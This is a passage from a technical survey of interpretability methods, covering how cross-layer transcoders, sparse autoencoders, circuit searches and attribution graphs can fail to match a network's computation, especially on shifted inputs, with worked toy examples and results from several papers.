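The training loss favors this shortcut. The loss is lower when reconstruction is accurate and few features are active, and a feature that is already active can contribute to further layers with little added penalty. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so the extra contributions add no penalty. Anthropic's penalty also depends on the length of each feature's decoder vectors, but it joins the vectors for all layers into one long vector and uses the length of that. If a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers, the joined vector has length √10, or about 3.2. With ten separate features of the same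 strength, one for each layer, the lengths would add up to 10.

The paper therefore suggests, but doesn't test, adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that the single feature would also have a penalty of 10. Someone who had tried a similar change on CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models replied online that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. The change leaves part of the incentive in place, since one active feature is still fewer than ten.

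### Agreement on inputs and agreement on steps

In the same online discussion, a reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the network's, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought a surrogate's unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about off-distribution behaviour. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, one could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method children learn at school.

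The toy network itself supplies a good test of the disagreement. This formula computes i in one step:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term detects one of the four inputs that make the expression true. The formula agrees with the two-step network on those 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1, because both give ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3) throughout this range. Testing thousands of new inputs within it would therefore find no error, but the formula would still wrongly predict that setting e to 0 has no effect on i.

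Outside the range, the network and the formula can disagree. With a = 0, b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network has g = 2 and i = 1, while the formula gives 0. Agreement on a wider range of inputs is therefore useful evidence about the mechanism, but researchers would have to know how far to widen the range.

As with tied circuits, whether the one-step formula is good enough depends on the planned use. It is good enough when inputs change within a known range, but it would mislead someone who plans to edit an intermediate value or wants to know whether a model works through a problem or has memorised the answer.

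### Signs of collapse in language models

The same researchers looked for collapsed steps in real models, starting with GPT-2 Small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, in an otherwise matched setup. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features at every layer, so the structure of the activations alone doesn't explain the CLT's imbalance.

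They also traced circuits in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had trained. With the cross-layer transcoder, almost all of the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily through the network. Some of this difference could be due to how the two groups trained their transcoders.

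Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had features that activate on lists of present-tense verbs and make another such verb more likely. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

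The steering results are good evidence that the CLT left out something that affects the prediction. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the per-layer account. The researchers accept that the model may use a shallow lookup while the per-layer transcoders add steps it doesn't perform, and they call their evidence from real models "preliminary".

A larger CLT shows a less extreme pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They allowed 360 active features per token, and the division between layers was learned in training. Layer 16, near the middle of the network, had the most active features, with an average of 14.4. The number also peaked at layer 16 in a CLT with Anthropic's type of activation function. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

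These results count against the idea that CLTs always rely mostly on first-layer features. However, layer 3 still received 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to the small penalty for letting early features contribute to later layers. The CLT may be skipping steps in the network's computation, but it may also be correct, since several layers of a network may jointly build up a single feature. An edit between the layers can distinguish these cases, as in the Boolean network, but counting active features can't.

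### Testing every subcircuit of a tiny network

Circuits raise a related problem because several can fit a network equally well. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in one XOR network. A later series of online posts, including *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, examines which tests can narrow down such a list. Its networks compute logic gates and are small enough, with two hidden layers of two to four neurons, for a computer to check every possible subcircuit.

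The series first identifies each candidate by the neurons it keeps. It puts the leading candidates for an XOR network, numbered 34 and 44, through increasingly strict tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The four ordinary inputs | Several candidates are perfect |
| Noisy inputs, and inputs scaled up, such as (0, 10) for (0, 1) | 34 and 44 remain too close to separate |
| Edits to shared neurons, using ordinary values | 34 tracks the network slightly better than 44 |
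| Edits to shared neurons, using extreme values | Most candidates pass |
| Edits to neurons outside the circuit, using ordinary values | 34 and 44 both pass |
| Edits to neurons outside the circuit, using extreme values | Every candidate fails |
| Counterfactual tests of the circuit (sufficiency, necessity) | Several candidates are perfect |
| Counterfactual tests of everything else (completeness, independence) | 34 alone scores highest |
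| The same tests on versions of 34 with different connections | All versions tie |

The counterfactual tests use activation patching between runs on a "clean" and a "corrupted" input. A circuit is sufficient if patching its clean activations into the corrupted run restores the clean output, and necessary if patching its corrupted activations into the clean run destroys that output. The other two tests patch everything outside the circuit. The circuit is complete if patching clean activations into the rest of the corrupted run can't restore the clean output, and independent if patching corrupted activations into the rest of the clean run doesn't disturb that output.

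More extreme tests weren't always more informative. The neurons use the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, so an extreme edit probably pushed most candidates to the same flat region. Every candidate failed under extreme edits outside the circuit, so these tests didn't help choose between them either. But the failures show that neurons outside the circuit can affect the output in states the network doesn't normally reach.

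The results also depended on how the network was trained. The network in the table learned XOR from inputs with random noise added. In another network, trained with almost no noise, circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47 but worse on scaled inputs. The four exact XOR inputs do little to determine what a network should do on other inputs, so its behaviour there depends partly on chance details of training, and different subcircuits can preserve different parts of that behaviour.

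The circuits that remain tied at the end have the same neurons but different connections. Measurements of activations had narrowed the candidates to one set of neurons, but they didn't determine which neuron passes information to which. The evidence also comes from only a few tiny networks, so it doesn't establish that completeness and independence are generally the best tests.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

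In a larger network, researchers can't inspect every candidate and have to rely on a score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small networks with known computations. They swapped some components of each model's known circuit for others, keeping the circuit the same size. They then replaced all signals from outside each circuit and scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's.

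For each pair of circuits, they compared this score with how often each circuit gave the network's answer on new prompts. When the outside signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored better in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When zeros replaced those signals, this happened in 8.4% to 70.2% of pairs. On one task, zeroing also gave the worse circuit the better score in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the circuit with the better score gave the network's answer 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

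Geng and colleagues suggest that replacing the outside signals changes the circuit's operating conditions, so a circuit can score well because it handles artificial inputs well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to zeroing, because their measure of behaviour on new prompts also takes its outside signals from other prompts. Even so, reversals this large mean that a better search for circuits wouldn't be enough, because the search can find the right circuit and that circuit can still score too low to be chosen.

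### Familiar concepts in a new combination

Surrogates of activations can also fail when an input combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* using artificial activations. Each activation is the sum of a few known concepts with strengths between 0 and 1, and there are more concepts than dimensions.

Their smallest example encodes three concepts, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃, in a two-dimensional activation. At most two concepts are present at a time. The training data pair the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. The task is to predict whether z₁ is above 0.5.

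For illustration, let the three directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The activation is then

y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

In the training data, either z₃ is zero and the first coordinate equals z₁, or z₁ is zero and the first coordinate is at most zero. A linear probe that outputs "yes" when the first coordinate is above 0.5 therefore always detects correctly whether z₁ is above 0.5 on this data. But a test activation with z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6 is (0.2, −0.6), so the probe wrongly outputs "no". If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe misses three-quarters of the test cases in which z₁ is above 0.5.

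An SAE with one feature per concept has the same problem. To give the right strengths on all the training data, its feature for the first concept has to be ReLU(y₁), where y₁ is the first coordinate, and its feature for the third has to be ReLU(−y₁). These can't both be positive, so the SAE can't register both concepts at once. The two never appeared together in training, but they do in the test activation, where the SAE gives strengths of 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

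Sparse coding replaces the fixed encoder with a new search for each activation. Given the concept directions, it looks for the strengths that reproduce the activation with the smallest total. In this example, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so many answers fit:

| Strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Activation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.6) | 1.4 |
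| (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.2, −0.6) | 1.7 |
| (1.0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.6) | 2.0 |

If strengths can't be negative, the smallest total gives the correct answer. The search never uses the training combinations, so a new combination is no harder than an old one.

The search needs the right directions, however. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied them, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on questions about new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When it learned the directions from data, it was still more accurate than a linear probe with up to 500 concepts (92% versus 83%), but less accurate with many more. At 10,000 concepts, its estimated strengths correlated with the true ones at only about 0.3.

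SAEs learned directions that were substantially wrong, and replacing an SAE's encoder with a search that used the same directions barely helped. The three-concept illustration shows only part of this problem, because it assumes correct directions and only the encoder fails. With 100 concepts, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise sparse coding's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, but the SAEs' codes remained worse than a probe on the raw activations regardless of the number of examples.

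There is a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to struggle in real models too. If a model represents a million concepts, with 100 present at once, a non-linear search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions. But nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents or how many are present at once.

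On real activations, the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks using Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The test texts combined concepts in much the same way as the training texts, so these scores don't measure the failure on new combinations. Testing for it would require natural text with known combinations of concepts left out of training, which no public benchmark provides.

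## Measuring fidelity on shifted inputs

Researchers seldom know which combinations of concepts in natural text are new to a surrogate, but they can control this exactly in an artificial language. Friedman and colleagues fitted surrogates on one set of nested brackets, tested them on others, and then looked for the same failures in computer code.

### Brackets with new structures

Their main language has 20 types of bracket, and the training strings nest them up to 10 deep. The networks have two layers with one attention head each, and the task is to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening brackets they match. This requires tracking depth, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The first layer appears to calculate the depth. The second uses it to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket, whose type determines the answer.

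Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first was the projection onto a few main directions. The second, clustering, replaced each vector that determines attention with the nearest of a few typical vectors. The third, one-hot attention, put all of the attention on the highest-scoring token. Only projection and clustering depend on a sample of training strings.

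| Test strings | Network's accuracy | Projection and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures from training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New structures, no deeper than in training | Nearly perfect | Much poorer match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Much poorer match | Slightly more accurate than the network |

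Someone who relied on the projection would underestimate how well the network generalises. The one-hot attention surrogate passed the test on new structures, but relying on it would lead them to overestimate how well the network generalises to greater depths.

The projections kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost some of the finer detail. The coarse information can be enough for simple strings. After `( [ { }`, the depth is 2 and the most recent opening bracket at an even depth is `[`, so a surrogate that only distinguishes odd from even depths would correctly predict `]`. After `( [ { < > }`, the depth is again 2 and the correct answer is again `]`, but the most recent opening bracket at an even depth is now `<`, at depth 4, so the same surrogate would wrongly predict `>`.

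A shift in the inputs doesn't fully explain this failure. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings from the same distribution as the training data, and the projection failed on them too, with results nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. There are so many possible structures that almost every fresh string has a new one. Only short structures recur, so the test strings with familiar structures had at most 30 tokens. The near-perfect match on those strings therefore came from an unusually easy test. The match was also poorer on short strings with new structures, so length isn't the whole explanation.

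The results for deeper nesting do concern a real shift. A projection onto eight dimensions often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the network itself still succeeded. The network probably uses additional directions to separate these depths, and a projection computed from a sample that lacks these depths can drop those directions.

### Code in other programming languages

For a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original network got right. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant, although the test used only three trained networks.

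The average hides large differences between tasks. The gap was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which a network can often predict from the last few characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The worst case was a head that seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. When its vectors were reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

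Some shifts did not visibly reduce fidelity. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a separate task, translating instructions into commands, new combinations with the verb "jump" also produced no gap, though longer sequences produced a small one. How unfamiliar an input looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a surrogate will fail on it, and it matters more whether the network relies on something the surrogate left out.

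Fitting the surrogate on a wider range of inputs might help, but a feature that accounts for little of the variance can still matter for generalisation. A method that keeps only the highest-variance directions may drop such a feature even when the sample includes the relevant examples.

### How a shift can rotate the active subspace

Lim and colleagues developed a geometric account of the problem for SAEs and transcoders. They summarise a layer's activations h on some body of text by the matrix

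M = average of h·hᵀ

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that carry most of the activations' squared length. The first r of them span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. They summarise the surrogate in a similar way, by the r main directions of its decoder matrix. If Π(new) and Π(surrogate) are the matrices that project onto these two subspaces, the "faithfulness gap" is

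Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(surrogate)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

Their first proposition limits how far the active subspace can rotate. If Δ₀ is the gap between the old and new active subspaces, then

Δ₀ ≤ (2/g) · ‖M(new) − M(old)‖

where g is the drop from the r-th eigenvalue of M(old) to the next one. A small change in M can cause a large rotation only if the active directions barely stand out from the rest.

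The second proposition concerns the error from projecting the new activations onto the surrogate's subspace. Let the excess error be the amount by which this exceeds the smallest error possible with r dimensions. Then

(g′/2) · Δ² ≤ excess error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) · Δ²

where g′ is the corresponding drop for M(new), and λ₁ and λ_d are its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

For the earlier activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), the eigenvalues of M are 100 and 1. With r = 1, the active direction is horizontal. If a new kind of text rotates all four activations by 30 degrees, the gap is √2 · sin 30°, or about 0.71. Projecting the rotated activations onto the old direction gives an average squared error of 25.75, compared with 1 for the best direction. The excess is 24.75, and in this simple case both sides of the second proposition equal it exactly.

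The first proposition is much less informative here because its upper bound on the gap, 1.41, is the maximum for any two directions. M can also change a great deal without any rotation. If the new text doubled every activation, M would become four times as large and the gap would stay at zero.

"Active" here means large, which is not the same as important to the output. A surrogate could therefore track the active subspace perfectly through any shift and still miss what determines the output.

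### Gaps in two language models

Lim and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. They used three kinds of new text: web pages that postdate each model's training data, company financial filings, and prompts from HaluEval, a benchmark designed to provoke false statements from language models. They call the HaluEval prompts adversarial, but nobody had searched for prompts on which these surrogates fail. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

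| Surrogate | Ordinary text | Later web pages | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoder results fit the geometric account well. Later web pages barely change the gap, while filings and HaluEval prompts change it substantially.

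The SAE results fit this account poorly, because it assumes that a surrogate starts out close to the old active subspace, and the SAEs were already far from that subspace on ordinary text. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would have a gap of about 10.8, so on filings the SAE's main directions were no closer to the active subspace than random ones. The SAE may still have been useful there, since its 64 main directions are probably a poor summary of what its 24,576 features can represent.

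### Correcting the surrogate for new text

To reduce the gap, Lim and colleagues propose the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, which changes a surrogate's decoder but not its encoder. Each input therefore activates the same features at the same strengths as before, but the features may point in new directions. The method needs about 2,000 unlabeled prompts of the new kind.

Its first step rotates the old decoder W into the new active subspace:

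W′ = U(new) · T · U(old)ᵀ · W

The columns of U(new) span the new active subspace, and those of U(old) are the old decoder's main directions. T is a rotation or reflection, chosen to keep W′ as close as possible to W.

The second step refits the decoder to the new activations. It looks for the W and b that minimise

average of ‖h − Wz − b‖² + p·‖(I − Π(new))W‖² + q·‖W − W′‖²

where z holds the feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises directions outside the new subspace, and the third penalises departures from the rotated decoder. Both steps have exact solutions, so the method needs no gradient descent. It took half a second for GPT-2, not counting the search for good settings, while retraining a surrogate took about 39 minutes.

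The 30-degree example shows why rotating the feature alone may not be enough. An activation at (10, 0) moves to (8.66, 5), but the encoder still uses the horizontal coordinate, so it outputs a strength of 8.66. The rotated feature then produces a vector in exactly the right direction but 13% too short. Refitting can correct this by lengthening the feature's direction vector.

In practice, rotation alone can noticeably reduce a surrogate's faithfulness. Lim and colleagues tested each step on the GPT-2 transcoder with HaluEval prompts, using r = 32. They scored each version by comprehensiveness, the effect of removing its top features.

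| Version | Gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcoder | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely gave the worst score, so the size of the gap does not reliably show whether the features matter to the output. Refitting without rotation produced half of the total improvement. Rotation alone helped the GPT-2 SAEs, where Lim and colleagues kept 512 of the 768 dimensions, and raised comprehensiveness on financial filings from 0.67 to 0.81.

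### Whether the shift had reduced fidelity

Lim and colleagues say that explanations generally don't stay faithful when the inputs shift. To check this, we need the same scores on ordinary text. They report these in a separate experiment, using held-out text from each surrogate's training source. The table gives the transcoders' comprehensiveness before and after the correction.

| Text | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after | Pythia, before | Pythia, after |
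|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out text | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Later web pages | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Financial filings | 1.03 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

Of the six uncorrected scores on shifted text, only GPT-2's score on HaluEval is below the score on ordinary text. The Pythia SAE shows a similar pattern, with 1.44 on ordinary text and 1.54, 1.69 and 1.43 on the three shifted sets. The prompts differ between sets, so small differences mean little, but the scores do not show the general decline that the theory suggests. The correction also raised the scores on ordinary text, so at least some of its benefit does not come from repairing a shift.

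It is also unclear whether a higher score is better above 1. At 1.65, the features outside the top 32 must count strongly against the answer. This could equally reflect how the network works or be an artefact of the refitted decoder.

The increase in cross-entropy is easier to interpret, and it was small even before the correction. The largest increase for an uncorrected surrogate of GPT-2 or Pythia was 0.047, for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%. The correction reduced the increase to 0.0014, but using twice as many activations raised it to 0.012, so the exact size of the improvement is not robust. The Pythia SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.025 on ordinary text and by no more than that on any shifted set.

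One of the paper's examples shows a much larger change, but Lim and colleagues picked its three features for their effect in the corrected version. For a prompt whose next word is "American", these features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities in the original transcoder, with a score of −0.55. After the correction, they scored +1.39. When Lim and colleagues picked nationality features using only the original transcoder and tested them on new prompts, the average score rose from 1.31 to 1.39.

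They compared the correction with several kinds of retraining, and it usually scored best. But they chose its settings separately for each model and kind of text by monitoring comprehensiveness and cross-entropy, two of the measures they report. Retraining on the new text also seems to have gone badly. It should have been hard to beat, but on HaluEval it lowered the GPT-2 transcoder's comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.53. On the larger Llama-3.1 8B, the correction raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794.

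The experiments give good evidence that a quick refit to new text improves reconstruction on that text, but much weaker evidence that these shifts had made the surrogates unfaithful.

### The text used to fit the surrogate

A surrogate might be more faithful on unfamiliar text if researchers trained it on different data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model generated from an empty prompt. They argue that web text includes material the model has not learned, and that an SAE trained on it may learn features that describe the text rather than the model.

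They compared these SAEs, which were trained on the model's own text, with others trained on two public collections, FineWeb and the Pile. On five sets of text, they replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions. The FineWeb SAEs raised cross-entropy considerably more than those trained on the model's own text and were less consistent across the five sets. The Pile SAEs did about as well as those trained on the model's own text, so the training text probably doesn't need to be written by the model. The Pile may cover more kinds of writing than FineWeb.

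Cho and colleagues also checked whether two SAE training runs with different random starting points found the same features. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart in the other run. For Pythia-2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text and between 13% and 22% with collections of instructions and answers, which are unlike the model's training text. In five other models, the model's own text never gave the highest share. For Llama-3.1 8B, the share was 9% with the model's own text and 11% with the Pile. An SAE can evidently reconstruct several kinds of text well while most of its features depend on the random starting point.

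Lim and colleagues compared a GPT-2 transcoder trained on the model's own text with an ordinary transcoder. On HaluEval, the first had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.737 for the ordinary one, and raised cross-entropy slightly more. Training on the model's own text doesn't seem to prepare a surrogate for prompts that the model would never write.

### Circuits found from different prompts

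The search for a circuit also depends on a sample of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a method finds the same circuit when the prompts change. The method estimates how much each connection affects the answer on each prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. They applied it to GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three tasks: completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John", making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt.

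The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The error in the table is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

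If two circuits have 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14, and an overlap of 0.80 means they share about 18.

Resampling the prompts causes more instability than rewording them. Resampling draws prompts with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out roughly a third, which has a similar effect to using a smaller sample. The instability therefore seems to come more from having too few prompts than from changing their style. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

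They traced part of the problem to the individual connections. In GPT-2 Small, on the "Mary" and "John" task, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, so connections near the cut-off can easily enter or leave the circuit by chance.

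The experiment doesn't measure a single circuit's fidelity on new inputs. Circuits that share few connections may still behave alike, as the tied explanations of small networks did. The high error rates are a more immediate concern, because a circuit that disagrees with the network on 44% of prompts is a poor surrogate even on unchanged inputs.

### Classifiers built on SAE features

Another way to test features under a shift is to train a classifier on them and see how well it works on new data. According to Lim and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in 2025 that SAE features did worse on language tasks with shifted inputs than dense baselines, which use the whole activation. The team said in the report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

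Results for images are more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final representations of three networks, DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. For each network, they trained one linear classifier on the original representation and another on the SAE's features, then tested both on images with the same categories but a different appearance. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

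| Images | DINOv2 | With SAE | CLIP | With SAE | ResNet | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

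Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features generalise better than the original representations. This is true of DINOv2 on three of the four shifted sets and of CLIP on two, but never of ResNet. With DINOv2, SAE features lose nearly nine points on art and cartoons, which outweighs their gains on the other three sets. Averaged over all four, they are slightly worse for DINOv2 and CLIP and three points worse for ResNet. CLIP's gain on new photographs is about the same as on ordinary ones, so it may have little to do with the shift.

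The gains on difficult photographs with DINOv2 are still evidence against the claim that sparse features always generalise worse. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty gave results similar to those from the original representation, which suggests that sparsity caused the differences. However, Olson and colleagues note that the original representations might have scored higher if their classifiers had been tuned more extensively.

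All of these scores measure accuracy against the correct labels, which can rise while fidelity falls, as in the house-price example. To measure fidelity, researchers could count how often the two classifiers give the same answer for an image, even if that answer is wrong.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Researchers can't test a surrogate in advance on every kind of input it will receive. But they can measure an SAE's reconstruction error on each new input, because running the network produces the activation that the SAE is trained to reconstruct. A large error shows that the SAE's features leave out much of that activation.

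Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use this to decide when to steer. They work with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for written labels. Their method amplifies the SAE features that are active on the image by a factor γ, decodes the change into a vector v, and adds λ·v to the image's vector x. (They then rescale the result to its original length.) Let b be the centre learned by the SAE and e = x̂ − x its reconstruction error. The decoded features add up to x̂ − b, which equals (x − b) + e. The steered vector is therefore

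x + λ·v = x + α·(x − b) + α·e, with α = λ(γ − 1)

The middle term moves the image away from the average image, which exaggerates whatever makes it distinctive. The last term is an unwanted push caused by the SAE's mistakes. If μ is the average vector and FVU(x) is the fraction of variance unexplained for this one image, ‖e‖²/‖x − μ‖², then

length of the unwanted push = α · √FVU(x) · ‖x − μ‖

Since b is close to μ, the unwanted push is about √FVU(x) times as long as the intended one. At an FVU of 0.04 it is 20% as long, and at 0.64 it is 80% as long. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore do not steer when the FVU is high and use CLIP's ordinary prediction instead.

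The errors can substantially lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, one version of CLIP was 56.6% accurate. Replacing its vectors with SAE reconstructions lowered this to between 31% and 39%, depending on the variant. Steering instead raised accuracy from 56.6% to 58.1%, because it keeps the original vector and adds only a scaled-down error.

When reconstruction is perfect, the formula gives a steered vector of x + α·(x − b), whatever the individual features are. Anyone could make the same edit with an average image and no SAE. A low error therefore shows that this particular edit is safe from the SAE's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the features have the right labels or whether amplifying just one of them would work.

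The toy models illustrate which failures reconstruction error can detect. In the three-concept example, the SAE left its third feature inactive on the activation (0.2, −0.6), and the other two can't produce a negative second coordinate. The squared error is therefore at least 0.36, or 90% of the activation's squared length of 0.40, so measuring reconstruction error on new inputs would have revealed the failure. A similar check would have caught the failure of Olah's transcoder on (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), where its output was half the correct value.

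The SAE that explained 99% of the variance but lost the only coordinate the network used would have passed the same check. Running the rest of the network on the SAE's reconstruction would reveal the loss. This requires an extra partial run for each input, but it is a sensible second check before steering. Neither check would catch the cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step calculation with a single step, because it reproduced every activation perfectly.

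A researcher also has to decide how much error is too much. One option is to set a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If it then flags 30% of a new batch, the surrogate is probably unreliable across that batch, including on many inputs just below the threshold. If it still flags about 1%, the new inputs are no harder to reconstruct than the old ones, though processing them may still require a direction that the SAE never learned because it carries so little variance.

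## Testing whether surrogates predict the effects of ablation and steering

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a surrogate reaches its results by the same steps as the network. A more direct test is to predict an edit's effect from the surrogate, make the edit in the network, and compare the predicted and actual effects. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

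### Predictions from an attribution graph

Their predictions come from an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the local replacement model on a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

strength of s × w

where w is constant on that prompt because the local model freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors. The weights of all the arrows into t add up to t's input.

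An edit also spreads along longer routes. To estimate the total influence of one node on another, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the weights and rescale them so that the weights on the arrows into each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each route and sum the products over routes of every length. If s supplies half of t's input, t supplies 40% of u's, and no other route leads from s to u, the influence of s on u is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

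To edit the network, researchers multiply a feature's strength by a chosen factor, such as 0 to ablate it or −1 to reverse it. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and a change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next. Adding the feature's direction at every layer during an ordinary run could therefore count its effect twice. To avoid this, they pick a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs in that range once, and hold them fixed while the later layers respond.

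This procedure guarantees part of the result. The researchers freeze attention in the edited network too, so a direct arrow describes simple addition. If the edited range reaches the layer of the feature at the end of the arrow, that feature must respond as predicted. The effects after that are uncertain. If, in the graph, s excites t, t excites u, and u makes a word more likely, then editing s tests whether u and the word's probability respond.

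### How agreement falls with distance

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the final digits and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 suppressed the final-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new final digit could come from adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would be suppressed but did not reliably predict the new answer.

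Case studies like this are a lenient test. Ameisen and colleagues typically edited several related features together, checked only the direction of the effects, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

They also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and recording the relative change in every downstream feature. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which connections matter most. It is little evidence that they predict the size of an effect, since a rank correlation uses only the order, and no evidence that they predict its direction, since both quantities are unsigned.

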